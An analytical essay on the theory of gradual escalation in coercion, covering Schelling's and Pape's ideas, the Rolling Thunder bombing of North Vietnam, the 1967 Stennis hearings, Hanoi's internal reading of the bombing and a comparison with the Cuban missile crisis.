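# Critiques of Gradual Escalation in Coercion, from the Vietnam Air Campaigns to Limits on AI

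## What gradual coercion is and why strategists favoured it

Gradualism, or graduated escalation, means raising pressure on an opponent in small steps, with a chance for the opponent to yield between them. The best-known example is the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 (Operation Rolling Thunder), whose failure damaged gradualism's reputation among soldiers. In *Airpower and Gradual Escalation*, Huggins (2000), then a US Air Force major, wrote that most officers would not even consider it. He thought they should, because NATO had just bombed Yugoslavia gradually and Yugoslavia had given in.

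The dispute extends beyond air power, because any government that has to answer a rival's slow breach of an agreed limit, whether on enriching uranium or developing AI, faces much the same choice between small steps and a heavy blow.

### The terms

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what an opponent chooses to do, without taking the choice away by force. A kidnapper who demands a ransom is coercing the family. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), contrasted coercion with brute force, which means taking what one wants without the opponent's cooperation. Mueller (2007), in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, classes Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as brute force because Israel wanted the reactor gone and probably did not expect to change Iraqi minds. As Biddle (2020) stresses in *Coercion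 Theory*, the target decides how coercion ends, and that makes coercion hard even for a much stronger side.

Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an opponent from starting something, as a sign outside a house advertising a burglar alarm does. Compellence is meant to make an opponent stop, undo or begin something. Schelling gives an example from June 1945 in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book. French troops had occupied a piece of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French withdrew. Schelling coined the word "compellence" because, according to his *Preface to the 2008 Edition*, "coercion" also covers deterrence.

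Most writers think compellence is harder than deterrence because the coercer usually has to move first and keep going until the target acts, whereas a deterrer can make a threat and wait. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, reports a count in which 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deterrent threats. The gap disappeared once the count allowed for the losses each side expected from a war, and Pape doubted that the two samples were comparable, so the figures are weak support at best.

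Punishment is coercion that works by making resistance painful, for instance by cutting off a city's electricity until the government yields. Denial works by convincing the opponent that its plan will fail, for instance by wrecking the fuel dumps and bridges that an invading army needs. Pape, who uses "coercion" for compellence alone, put both into one equation for the value that a target places on holding out:

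R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

B is what the target hopes to keep or gain by resisting, and p(B) is its chance of getting it. C is the harm it risks, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The target concedes when R drops below zero. Punishment raises C, and denial lowers p(B). Gradualism, in the form Pape calls a risk strategy, mainly raises p(C). The coercer does a little harm now so that the target expects much more later.

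In an invented example, B is 100, p(B) is 0.6, C is 80 and p(C) is 0.5. R is then 60 minus 40, or 20, and the target holds out. A coercer could make R negative by raising C above 120, raising p(C) above 0.75, or cutting p(B) below 0.4.

### What a coercer can grade

Schelling never defined gradualism in his writings, as Huggins confirmed by writing to him. Huggins defined it as a step-by-step increase in military force, combined with a threat against things the adversary values, to make the adversary accept the coercer's demands. This definition is broad, so it helps to distinguish four things that a coercer can vary separately.

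A coercer can vary the size of each step, meaning how much harm it does, and the time between steps, which may be a day or several months. It can also vary the value of its targets. In Pape's sketch, a campaign of the kind Schelling had in mind might begin with targets chosen for show, then move to military sites, the economy and finally cities. The coercer can also vary how certain the harm from the next step is. In one of Schelling's cases, if Cuba turns off the water to the American base at Guantánamo, the garrison suffers a known loss every day. A Soviet pilot who buzzes an airliner on the way to Berlin usually causes no harm, but each pass risks a crash that neither side wants.

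The amount of force in a campaign, its pace, the harm it does to the target and the credibility of its threats do not have to increase together. An air force can drop more bombs every month and still spare everything that the target's leaders care about. A navy can impose a full blockade in one afternoon, but nobody will go hungry for weeks. The complaint that a campaign was "too gradual" is therefore vague unless the critic specifies whether the force was too small, the pace too slow, the harm too light or the threat too doubtful. Mueller also points out that nothing in the logic of coercion requires a coercer to limit its force, so compellence does not have to be gradual.

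### Limited war

Strategists' preference for small steps grew out of a problem with nuclear deterrence. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter aggression. This was cheap, and Eisenhower wanted a balanced budget. But as the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, a threat to start a nuclear war over a local attack became hard to believe, and Eisenhower's emphasis on nuclear forces had left American conventional forces unready to offer an alternative.

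Civilian scholars, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, looked for ways to use force short of nuclear war. Robert Osgood's *Limited War* (1957) treated limited war as an instrument of diplomacy and argued that policy should set its goals and resources, and that political leaders should direct it from the capital. In *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1959), General Maxwell Taylor called for forces that could respond to any challenge at an appropriate level. John F. Kennedy read the book before he ran for president and later made Taylor chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, described escalation as a ladder with forty-four rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show to an all-out nuclear "spasm".

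The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seemed to prove that gradual coercion worked. Huggins writes that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, concluded from it that slowly rising pressure could both keep a crisis under control and send messages to the other side. According to an article on the History News Network, McNamara and President Johnson took up Schelling's ideas early in 1964, when they wanted ways to step up action against North Vietnam. But Ellsberg, who had worked on both Cuba and Vietnam and later studied both, wrote in *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) that the similarities between the two approaches had never particularly struck him.

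Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, gives a less flattering account of the theory's appeal. In the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, he found that officials in 1961 and 1962 mostly discussed how to beat guerrillas through more patrols, more night work, and more effort to hold villages after clearing them. They talked more about signals as the stakes grew. In October 1961 Taylor proposed sending 6,000 to 8,000 combat troops, chiefly to show commitment, and McNamara turned him down largely because he thought the signal too weak. McNamara estimated that making a difference on the ground would take 208,000 Americans. Johnson was not prepared to send them in 1965, and signals required much less and let him put off the decision.

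Rosen identifies a motive for favouring gradualism, but a theory that suits a worried president may still be correct. His finding does make gradualism harder to judge. If governments choose small steps when they are already reluctant, then most gradual campaigns were waged by reluctant governments, and it is hard to separate the effects of gradualism from those of reluctance.

### Schelling's reasoning

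The argument for gradual coercion starts from the premise that a target yields to avoid future harm. As Schelling wrote, "It is the expectation of more violence that gets the wanted behavior." Harm already done gives the target no reason to yield, because yielding cannot undo it. Once a city is in ruins, for example, its government can no longer save it by making a deal. A coercer should therefore hold back a good part of its power.

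In compellence, words alone often fail to create that expectation. Schelling imagines someone who holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless another person moves. Nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Often the only way to commit oneself to an action is to start it. Because the coercer has to keep going until the target acts, it must choose an action it can itself endure for that long, which favours starting modestly. Schelling adds that landlords seldom remove tenants by physical force. They turn off the water and electricity and wait, since steady pressure works about as well and is less likely to start a fight.

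He also wanted the pressure to have some visible link with the demand, because the choice of action conveys information. If the Soviets harassed aircraft in the Berlin corridor, an airline would understand that the corridor was the issue, but if they harassed its polar flights over the same grievance, it would wonder what else they wanted. A visible link shows the limits of the demand, which helps win compliance without setting off a "spiral of reprisals and counteractions".

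The pressure must stop when the target complies. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person trusts that stopping will keep him safe. Schelling's ideal compellent action does little harm if the target complies and great harm if it does not, leaves enough time to comply, and ends automatically when the target gives way.

Huggins reads Schelling's ideal as a description of gradualism, which seems only half right. Schelling also wanted the action to be beyond recall once it had begun, so that only the target could avert the harm. He insisted on a deadline too, without which "tomorrow never comes". He ranked an action lower if the coercer could call it off whenever it lost heart. Being able to stop is useful if the coercer has misjudged its opponent, but it becomes a liability once the opponent knows about it. Schelling said that starting slowly carries less conviction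 than starting with greater momentum, and also less risk. This lack of conviction is the main complaint of later critics, who usually blame his book for gradualism.

### What the theory needs

The target has to know what the coercer wants. In Cuba the demand was simple. Washington wanted the missiles out, the Soviets could remove them, and American aircraft could check that they had. Schelling suspected that in Vietnam the Americans did not know how far Hanoi controlled the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, or which kinds of northern help mattered most to them. The Americans may have been demanding a result, as a father demands better school grades, without being able to name the actions that would produce it. Schelling also saw some merit in vagueness. Bombing makes any concession look like surrender, and a government can bend with less embarrassment if no journalist can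 tell exactly what it was supposed to do, so a coercer may have to give up some clarity.

The target also has to read the steps as the coercer means them. Huggins observes that Kahn's ladder is of little use if the two sides do not see the same rungs. *Some Thoughts on Graduated Escalation* (George 1965), a RAND memorandum comparing Vietnam with three earlier crises, also noted that the United States was dealing with four opponents in Vietnam: the Viet Cong, Hanoi, China and Russia. A pause that Washington intends as an opening for one of them may look like fatigue to another.

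The target must also believe that the next step will come and that it will hurt more than giving in. If the threatened harm is terrible enough, a threat can work even when it is unlikely to be carried out, and Mueller notes that even a small chance of nuclear attack carries weight. Conventional bombing does much less harm, so the target must think it more likely. By Pape's figures, the bombing of Japan in the Second World War, the deadliest bombing campaign ever against civilians, killed 900,000 people out of 70 million, or about 1.3 percent. A stake that looks limited to the coercer may also look much larger to the target, so a government can refuse even when it fully believes the threat. Biddle uses this difference in perceived stakes to explain the American failure against North Vietnam.

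### Three claims about small steps

The critics' first charge is that slow steps signal weak resolve, where resolve is how much loss and risk a side will accept to get its way. Pape argues that the target attributes the coercer's restraint to politics and concludes that the coercer will never go much further. In the invented example above, if p(C) falls from 0.5 to 0.3, R rises from 20 to 36 and the target has more reason to resist. The claim would be weakened by records showing that a target's leaders took small early steps as a warning of worse, or by a sudden blow that impressed nobody. The American raid on Libya in 1986 was sudden, and Pape codes it as a failure. But it was also a single raid, because, as he explains, neither the American public nor the European allies would have backed a longer campaign.

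Pape himself says that governments rarely escalate slowly unless politics prevents them from doing more. A target may learn of those political limits from the newspapers before the bombing starts, in which case a faster campaign by the same government might not have convinced it of the government's resolve either. To show that gradual escalation signals weakness, critics need evidence that the pace itself changed the target's mind.

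Slow steps give the target time to adapt, which means blunting the next step by, for example, dispersing stocks or building defences. In the example, if adapting brings C down from 80 to 50, the target will hold out even when it is sure that the harm is coming, because 60 minus 50 still leaves 10. A target that grew weaker during a long pause would count against this claim, and so would one that recovered just as well from a massive blow. Pape describes such a recovery from a massive blow. The Red Army lost more than 3 million men in 1941, against a prewar strength of 3.5 million, and the Soviets had largely rebuilt it by the next summer. He also allows an exception in the other direction, Iraq in the autumn of 1990, which could not make advanced equipment or import it through the blockade. Much seems to depend on whether the target can replace what it loses, so a fair test would have to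 compare slow and fast attacks on targets with a similar ability to do so.

Defenders of gradual coercion claim that small steps avoid spirals, in which each side treats the other's step as aggression and answers with a larger one. Pape's equation omits this risk because it includes only what the target stands to gain and lose, not what the target or a powerful ally might do in return. The claim is also the hardest of the defenders' to test, since the absence of a wider war does not show that small steps prevented one. It would be weakened if a small step drew a much larger reprisal, if a coercer finally crossed the line it had feared to cross and met no wider response, or if documents showed that the feared third party had no plan to intervene.

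Some psychological evidence weakens the case for gradual coercion. Pape reports that in both world wars, British civilians who had not lived through heavy air raids were keener on bombing Berlin than those who had, so light attacks may anger people more than they frighten them. But public feeling may not predict how a government will respond, since cabinets decide on reprisals.

A campaign can also avoid an escalation spiral and still look weak. If Washington holds back to keep China out of a war, Hanoi sees the same restraint and may conclude that Washington is unwilling to go much further.

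## Rolling Thunder, 1965–1968

In November 1964 the Viet Cong looked close to winning in South Vietnam, and President Johnson's advisers had three plans for him to choose from. William Bundy, a senior State Department official, went through them again at Johnson's request at a White House meeting on the 19th. Option A was to carry on as before and add reprisals for any spectacular Viet Cong attack, such as the recent one on the air base at Bien Hoa. Option B was a "hard/fast squeeze", a systematic programme of attacks on North Vietnam that did not rule out negotiations but did not immediately aim at them. Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze that would gradually increase the operations already under way against the North in order to bring about negotiations.

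In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964), Bundy describes Option B, the fast squeeze, as attacks "of increasing intensity". So both B and C would have escalated in steps, differing in pace and in how soon Washington wanted to negotiate. Much of the later dispute about gradualism was over whether the steps should be large and quick or small and slow.

The planners were already leaning towards Option C. William Bundy had drafted the options paper with John McNaughton, an aide to McNamara, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*. Bundy's brother McGeorge, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the drift to Option C would continue unless the president stopped it. Work on Option B was well advanced, but the case for negotiating and withdrawing had fallen behind because George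 Ball, the official responsible for it, was busy with other things.

*The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, found that officials wanted to show Hanoi that the United States was resolved, lift morale in Saigon and make the war more costly for the North. They hoped this would give Washington enough bargaining power to negotiate a settlement on something better than surrender terms. Most civilian officials thought that the prospect of more pressure mattered at least as much as the damage done, which is Schelling's argument in brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered that only a dramatic and forceful campaign would put real pressure on Hanoi.

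The Chiefs were confident that heavy bombing could change Hanoi's mind. The civilians who preferred gradual bombing had little confidence that bombing would work, and one assessment described only "some faint hope" of improving the situation. This fits Rosen's account of reluctant officials choosing small steps. Because they doubted the bombing, they probably wanted to be able to stop it, and the gradual plan, Option C, was easier to stop.

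### The first months

On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku, and within a day 49 US Navy jets bombed a barracks in North Vietnam. Three days after Pleiku the Viet Cong killed 23 Americans at Qui Nhon. Johnson ordered more raids, but this time the White House tied them to "continued acts of aggression" in general. Officials had decided to extend reprisals into a sustained campaign "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible". That may have made sense at home, where the government was saying as little as it could about the change, but imperceptible steps are poorly suited to sending a signal.

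Johnson approved the sustained campaign on 13 February. A coup in Saigon, a diplomatic initiative and then bad weather delayed the first raid until 2 March. That day, 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a small supply depot and a minor naval base (Parks 1982). The second raid did not come until 14 March.

By then Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, whose book had helped to make limited war respectable, had lost patience. On 8 March he cabled that the long gap between strikes, their light weight and the fuss over diplomatic feelers were weakening the signal to Hanoi. He wanted several weeks of raids moving steadily north. Five days later he complained that Washington was spending too much time choosing targets, since any target would do so long as the attacks kept their momentum. Taylor, a prominent advocate of graduated force, was thus calling the campaign too timid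 within a week of its first raid. He still accepted escalation in steps, but wanted the steps to be larger and closer together.

Johnson made the raids regular from 19 March. The Joint Chiefs had recommended a list of 94 fixed targets soon after he authorised the bombing, according to the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), but he did not approve it. American aircraft kept to a fairly small area in the south of North Vietnam.

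The Chiefs' formal proposals that spring were also somewhat gradual. In February, working within limits McNamara had set, they offered an eight-week plan that would strike targets in order of increasing risk. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, thought it inadequate. In March the Chiefs offered an escalating twelve-week plan, but they had not agreed on the later weeks and asked Johnson to adopt only the first phase. Johnson and McNamara refused to approve several weeks of strikes in advance and kept choosing targets week by week.

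In early April Johnson allowed American troops to go on the offensive in the South but kept the bombing at roughly its "slowly ascending tempo". John McCone, the director of central intelligence, objected that sending men to fight made sense only if the air strikes really hurt the North. On 20 April McNamara, Taylor and the military commanders met in Honolulu and agreed to hold the strikes at about their current level. They did not want to "kill the hostage" by destroying the valuable targets in and around Hanoi. McNamara then told the press that the main purpose of the bombing was interdiction, meaning attacks on the roads, railways and bridges that carried men and supplies south.

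These decisions changed how the campaign was supposed to work. The original plan relied on Hanoi's fear of the next step, and a plateau gave Hanoi less reason to fear it. From late April 1965, the United States was pursuing both denial, through interdiction, and punishment, through the hostage idea, with a force it had not sized for either.

### Pauses

Johnson first stopped the bombing on 13 May 1965. He told few people outside the government, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had diplomats send Hanoi a note saying that only an end to its attacks in the South would bring peace. The North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow returned the note, apparently unopened. Hanoi called the halt "a worn out trick of deceit and threat", and the bombing resumed on 18 May. A few hours later a North Vietnamese official in Paris seemed to soften Hanoi's terms, but attempts to find out what he meant failed.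 The Pentagon historians thought the pause had more to do with preparing for heavier bombing than with getting an answer.

A second bombing pause ran for 37 days, from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966. According to the chronology in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, another volume of the Pentagon Papers, McNamara had pressed for it to give Hanoi a last chance to save face and to prepare the American public for escalation. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, opposed it from the outset. The Joint Chiefs wanted to resume with "a sharp blow" and then increase the pressure without interruption, including by mining the ports. William Bundy wanted to start low and build up again. Johnson resumed the bombing without spectacular targets, which was closer to Bundy's advice.

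In Schelling's ideal, pressure ends when the target complies, but Johnson paused the bombing when Hanoi had done nothing, then resumed it near the lowest level of intensity. The Chiefs' objection was more practical. They said the North had taken massive advantage of the 37-day pause, and they opposed the shorter holiday truces of the following winter for the same reason. According to testimony before the Senate subcommittee, in four days of the February 1967 truce for Tet, the lunar new year, the North moved supplies that would have taken at least 38 days to move under bombing. Meanwhile, in London, British prime minister Harold Wilson and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin were trying to start peace talks. Johnson extended the truce for them but then resumed bombing because of the resupply. That week Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, wrote to him that talks could begin only after an unconditional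 end to the bombing.

### The oil strikes of 1966

The Joint Chiefs proposed attacking North Vietnam's oil stores in early September 1965. McNamara rejected the idea as a dangerous escalation. They asked again in November, and by March 1966 they were calling oil the highest-priority action that Johnson had not yet approved. McNamara agreed that month and recommended hitting seven of nine storage sites, but Johnson put off a decision because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. Johnson decided to go ahead around the end of May. Wilson urged him to reconsider, and Rusk asked him to wait until a Canadian envoy had visited Hanoi. Bad weather moved the strike from 24 to 25 June, and then Washington cancelled it because the news had leaked to the press. American aircraft bombed the depots on 29 June, almost ten months after the Chiefs' first request.

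By 1 August the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the raids had destroyed 70 percent of the North's large bulk fuel storage but only 7 percent of its dispersed storage. According to *To Hanoi and Back*, an Air Force history (Thompson 2000), the North Vietnamese had already moved fuel out of the tank farms and into barrels scattered around the country. In September American intelligence agencies found no sign of an oil shortage, weakening popular morale, or a transport problem that the North could not overcome. Analysts thought that Hanoi was even using the raids to press China and the Soviet Union for more aid.

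Thompson takes this as a lesson in the weakness of gradual bombing, and it is the critics' best example. But it does not show how much an earlier strike would have achieved. Three weeks before the raids, the CIA estimated that losing the bulk storage would not by itself stop Hanoi from supporting its essential war activities. If the CIA was right, the North needed too little oil for the loss to matter much, and a strike in September 1965 might have destroyed the tank farms without slowing the war. The delay did, however, give North Vietnam time to fill barrels, which are harder to hit than storage tanks.

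### The wider target list of 1967

American aircraft flew about 2,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) a month against the North in mid-1965 and about 12,000 a month by the autumn of 1966. Yet in 1966 they struck only 22 of the 242 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, which the Chiefs thought mattered most, and fewer than one sortie in a hundred went to a fixed target on that list. Most of the bombing hit roads, railways and other transport links well south of Hanoi and Haiphong, the main port.

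In December 1966 American aircraft hit targets in Hanoi. The raids came just as contacts through Polish diplomats appeared promising, and the North Vietnamese claimed extensive damage to civilian areas. After worldwide criticism, Johnson barred attacks within ten nautical miles of the city unless he authorised them himself.

Sharp wanted to widen the bombing, and in January 1967 he proposed six priorities for the year: electric power, industry, the whole transport system, military complexes, oil and the ports. Johnson approved no new kinds of target that month, but in February he allowed the mining of inland and coastal waterways and an attack on the Thai Nguyen iron and steel works. American aircraft bombed Thai Nguyen on 10 March, Haiphong's power plants on 20 April and two fighter airfields on 24 April. In August Johnson allowed strikes on targets in the buffer zone along the Chinese border,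 which he had previously forbidden for fear of drawing China in, and aircraft hit the main bridge over the Red River at Hanoi.

Approvals came faster in 1967, though the port of Haiphong remained off limits. The monsoon also severely reduced the number of targets aircraft could strike between mid-October and April, and several of the delays in 1965 and 1966 were due as much to cloud as to policy. A much faster campaign launched in February 1965 would have started during the monsoon.

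Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam at the end of March 1968 and the rest that autumn, although Hanoi had not given up its war in the South.

### How North Vietnam adapted

In early April 1965, a month into the campaign, the Joint Chiefs reported that the North Vietnamese were building a launch site for anti-aircraft missiles near Hanoi, and asked to bomb it before the missiles were ready. Washington did not act on the request at the time. By August 1967 the North had so many guns, missiles and fighter aircraft that the Senate subcommittee called its defences the world's most formidable, and the North had shot down more than 660 American aircraft. Losses were heaviest in 1967, when the Americans lost 321 aircraft by the count of White, a US Navy officer writing at the Army's staff college. Some of that rise must come from the choice of targets, since pilots regularly flew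 into the best-defended parts of the country that year, but they would have met weaker defences there in 1965.

Outside help made much of this possible. Chinese weapons could do little against American aircraft, so Hanoi depended on Soviet guns and missiles. China sent anti-aircraft units and engineers, who worked on roads and railways and guarded important installations in the north of the country. *We Don't Want a Munich* (Asselin, 2012), a study of Hanoi's diplomacy, notes that more than 320,000 Chinese troops had served in North Vietnam by March 1968. They freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South.

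The government also rearranged the economy. *Hanoi and Americanization of the War in Vietnam* (Asselin, 2005), an earlier article based on Communist Party documents, describes how workshops gradually replaced large factories and how provinces learned to feed and supply themselves. Most people lived in villages that had long run their own affairs, so they had less to adjust to than city dwellers would have had. The militia grew from 1.4 million in 1964 to 2 million in mid-1965.

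McNamara testified that North Vietnam had put more than 500,000 people, nearly 3 percent of its population of 18.5 million, to work maintaining and repairing roads, railways and other routes. They worked fast enough that many targets needed bombing again, but pilots often could not get permission to return, especially around Hanoi and Haiphong.

Imports mattered most. By McNamara's figures, North Vietnam imported about 5,800 tons of goods a day in 1967, perhaps 4,700 of them (some 80 percent) through Haiphong. It also imported practically all of its anti-aircraft ammunition. American bombers could destroy a depot in Hanoi, but they could not destroy the Soviet and Chinese factories that would resupply it. North Vietnam's position was nearly the opposite of Iraq's in 1990, when Iraq was under blockade.

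The evidence that the North adapted is solid, partly because people who disagreed about the bombing accepted most of the same figures. It is harder to say how much of this adaptation the slow pace caused. Delay clearly helped the North build its defences and scatter its fuel. But the party leadership decided to reorganise the economy at a meeting in late March 1965, less than four weeks after the first raid, and began a mass mobilisation in April, so some of the adaptation would have been under way before even the Chiefs' twelve-week plan had ended. A faster campaign that left Haiphong open would have destroyed more supplies at the start, but the North could then have imported replacements.

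### The Stennis report and McNamara's reply

In August 1967 the Senate Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by John Stennis of Mississippi, held hearings on the air war. It heard ten senior officers and McNamara, and on 31 August it published the first full statement of the case against gradualism. The senators blamed the disappointing results on civilian controls and on "the doctrine of 'gradualism'". They wrote that civilians had repeatedly overruled the officers, who wanted a hard, coordinated campaign against the North's vital targets. They argued that the long delay in approving targets had given the North time to disperse fuel, lay in reserves and build air defences, which had "almost certainly" added to American losses. They also wrote that areas closed to bombing had let the North collect war supplies in safety and send them south at night or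 in bad weather.

The senators recommended closing Haiphong, hitting every significant military target and cutting the routes from China. They acknowledged that China or the Soviet Union might react, but said the United States had accepted risks when it sent troops, and they deferred to the officers' unanimous view. They ruled out bombing civilians, which no witness had asked for.

Sharp, the first witness, testified that in the last three months, with a longer target list, "we have begun to hurt the enemy in his home territory". He argued for pressing harder and said that stopping the bombing would be a disaster. He also dismissed studies that found roads and railways could carry enough supplies if the navy mined Haiphong.

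Sharp had made this case from the beginning, though he had not asked for a single blow. In February 1965 he urged Washington to treat the raids as "pressures", not "reprisals", and to avoid early talks, so that Hanoi would find its war too damaging to continue. The Pentagon historians describe his policy then as one of graduated pressures, but much more forceful ones. In January 1966 he wanted to resume bombing at a substantially higher level. He objected to weak steps, the gaps between them and the pauses in the bombing.

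Almost all the officers testified that fewer restrictions would have meant fewer American casualties in South Vietnam. McNamara disagreed, saying that he had seen "no evidence of any kind" that a faster campaign would have reduced those casualties, and considerable evidence that it would not have. He thought Hanoi used Haiphong because it was convenient and could bring in what it needed through China by land and water. The Chiefs had recommended 57 targets that he had not authorised, and he said nobody had shown that they were worth American lives.

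The senators cited the weight of expert opinion, which was a poor answer to McNamara's request for evidence. They did not print the analyses he had in mind. He may have been thinking of the intelligence findings after the oil strikes, or of his own conclusion in November 1966 that the bombing had failed to push infiltration below what the war in the South needed. If the forces in the South could fight on very little, enough supplies would have reached them even under quicker interdiction. That is an argument against bombing at any pace, not a defence of gradualism. It also leaves open whether heavier bombing might have frightened Hanoi into stopping, because McNamara was answering a question about casualties.

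By 25 August 1967, according to the Senate subcommittee's figures, Washington had authorised strikes on 302 of the 427 targets on the combined list, or about 71 percent. Hanoi's terms had not softened at all, as the senators observed, and they took this as a reason to bomb the rest. A reader could as easily conclude that bombing the listed targets would influence Hanoi less than the Chiefs supposed. The critics would reply that bombing two-thirds of the list after the enemy had had thirty months to prepare does not show what bombing it in the first three months would have achieved.

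The senators wrote at length about time and damage but very little about signals, and they did not argue that Hanoi had taken the slow pace as a sign of weak resolve. One has to look for that claim in what Hanoi's leaders wrote to each other.

### How Hanoi read the bombing

In February 1965, before the sustained campaign began, American intelligence analysts wrote in *SNIE 10-3/1-65* (1965) that Hanoi's leaders probably expected to ride out a few more small raids while the American will to continue declined. They thought those leaders would also avoid showing weakness, because it would convince Washington that bombing worked. They also predicted that sustained attacks would probably make Hanoi look for a respite, which turned out to be wrong. Their view of what Hanoi expected resembles the critics' claim about resolve, but it was a guess that people could easily mistake for evidence.

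The Vietnamese documents, however, show that the leadership feared a wider war early in the bombing. In January 1965 party leaders still hoped to avoid war with the United States and build up the northern economy. In late March, after three weeks of very light raids, the Central Committee worried that the Americans might extend the ground war into the North. Asselin finds that the leaders were apprehensive about the near future and expected the Americans to fight savagely and resolutely. In May, North Vietnamese diplomats in Beijing said their leaders expected enemy attacks to destroy Hanoi and would not surrender even then.

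So Hanoi took the early steps as a warning of worse to come, as the theory of gradual coercion predicted. But the warning may have come from the American ground troops rather than the bombs. US Marines had landed at Da Nang on 8 March, and the party called its March meeting in response to the troops. The bombing and the troops arrived together, and the documents do not distinguish their effects.

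In November 1965 Le Duan, the party's first secretary and dominant figure, wrote to the commanders in the South that the arrival of 150,000 to 200,000 more American troops showed that the United States was "more determined in clinging to the South" (Le Duan 1965, *Thu Vao Nam* [*Letters to the South*]). He expected heavier air attacks on the North and planned for the possibility of half a million American soldiers. A month later, in his *Speech Given by Party First Secretary Le Duan to the 12th Plenum* (1965), he said the Americans were planning to intensify and expand the war. He wanted no talks until his side had broken the South Vietnamese army and the American will to fight.

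Le Duan did see limits to what Washington would do. He thought an invasion of the North was possible but unlikely, and he did not think the Americans could expand the war as far as they liked. His reasons were that they were reluctant to face the North's forces and the whole communist bloc, that opposition to the war was growing at home, and that other Western governments would not join in. Pape thought a target would notice political limits of this kind, but Le Duan did not infer them from the pace of the bombing, and he measured American determination mostly by the number of troops.

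Hanoi's estimate of p(C), the chance in Pape's equation of suffering much more harm, seems to have been high already. Hanoi held out because it believed that the prize was worth the harm and that it could win. Le Duan wrote that the North would defeat the air campaign however bad the damage was. To coerce Washington in turn, he set a goal of killing at least 40,000 to 50,000 Americans over the next few years.

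North Vietnam's leaders were as worried about looking weak as American leaders were. Asselin argues that they refused to negotiate partly because they thought talks would signal a lack of resolve, and that American intervention hardened them. They also felt that the Geneva agreement of 1954 had cheated them of a victory they had won on the battlefield. But in April 1965 an East German diplomat reported that some Vietnamese comrades were rethinking their position on talks, and in 1967 and 1968 the leadership purged members whom it considered too close to the Soviet line. These papers don't show whether a heavier attack would have strengthened the doubters or silenced them sooner.

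Hanoi's public statements are consistent with its private ones, though they are limited evidence. *Vietnam North* (Burchett, 1966), a sympathetic reporter's account, describes "prepare for the worst" as a working principle of the country's organisation even before the oil raids. On 17 July 1966, less than three weeks after the raids, Ho Chi Minh declared that the Americans could send a million men and thousands of aircraft without breaking Vietnamese will, but he was speaking to the world and had every reason to sound unafraid.

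The private record also has weaknesses. Party editors chose which documents to publish, and the volume for 1966 is the thinnest that Asselin had seen. Le Duan was also trying to keep up his commanders' spirits. Still, he could have encouraged them by saying that the slow bombing proved the Americans were half-hearted. In these two texts, he told them instead to expect more bombing.

The critics' best Vietnamese witness is Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel who had gone into exile. In a 1995 interview, he said that bombing all at once would have hurt Hanoi's efforts, but that bombing in slow stages had not worried it because there had been plenty of time to prepare. His firsthand account supports the claim about adaptation and suggests that the slow pace made the bombing less frightening. He did not say that the slow pace had led Hanoi to expect the Americans to give up.

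## Cuba in 1962 and Vietnam in 1965 compared

In October 1962, President Kennedy increased pressure on the Soviet Union gradually, and it took its missiles out of Cuba. This outcome counts against the claim that small steps signal weak resolve. Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND and later at Stanford, spent much of his career studying why coercion worked there and failed against North Vietnam.

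George's RAND memorandum on graduated escalation began as a briefing in November 1965, eight months into the bombing. He then took up the question with David Hall, a Stanford colleague, and William Simons, an Air Force colonel. Their book, *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), compared Cuba and the first months of the bombing with the 1961 crisis in Laos. The 1994 edition, by George and Simons, increased the number of cases to seven.

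### Ultimatums and try-and-see

George calls compellence "coercive diplomacy" when it is used defensively, to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already begun. It relies on threats and often on concessions. If the coercer uses force at all, it uses just enough to show it is willing to use more.

A full ultimatum combines a demand, a time limit, and a threat believable and painful enough to make the opponent comply. In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer leaves at least one of these implicit (Levy 2008, *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*). In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes a demand without a deadline or an explicit threat, applies some pressure, and waits for the effect before deciding what to do next. By 1994 George had added the "gradual turning of the screw", in which the coercer sets no deadline but threatens from the start to raise the pressure step by step rather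 than jump to decisive force.

An ultimatum differs from try-and-see in its deadline and threat, whatever the size of the steps, though turning the screw is gradual by definition. George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, his chapter of the 1971 book, complained that people arguing over fast and slow escalation had missed this. An air force that bombs heavily from the first day but with no deadline is still using try-and-see. A government can also move in tiny steps and finish with an ultimatum, as Kennedy did.

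### The missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for medium-range missiles in western Cuba. Analysts expected the missiles to be ready to fire in about ten days. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike. He settled on a naval blockade because it let him begin without shooting, although its supporters could not explain how stopping ships would remove missiles already on the island. McNamara argued only that a blockade would keep the other options open. Some advisers expected to go straight to an air strike if the blockade failed, while others expected a long series of intermediate steps, and they never settled the question.

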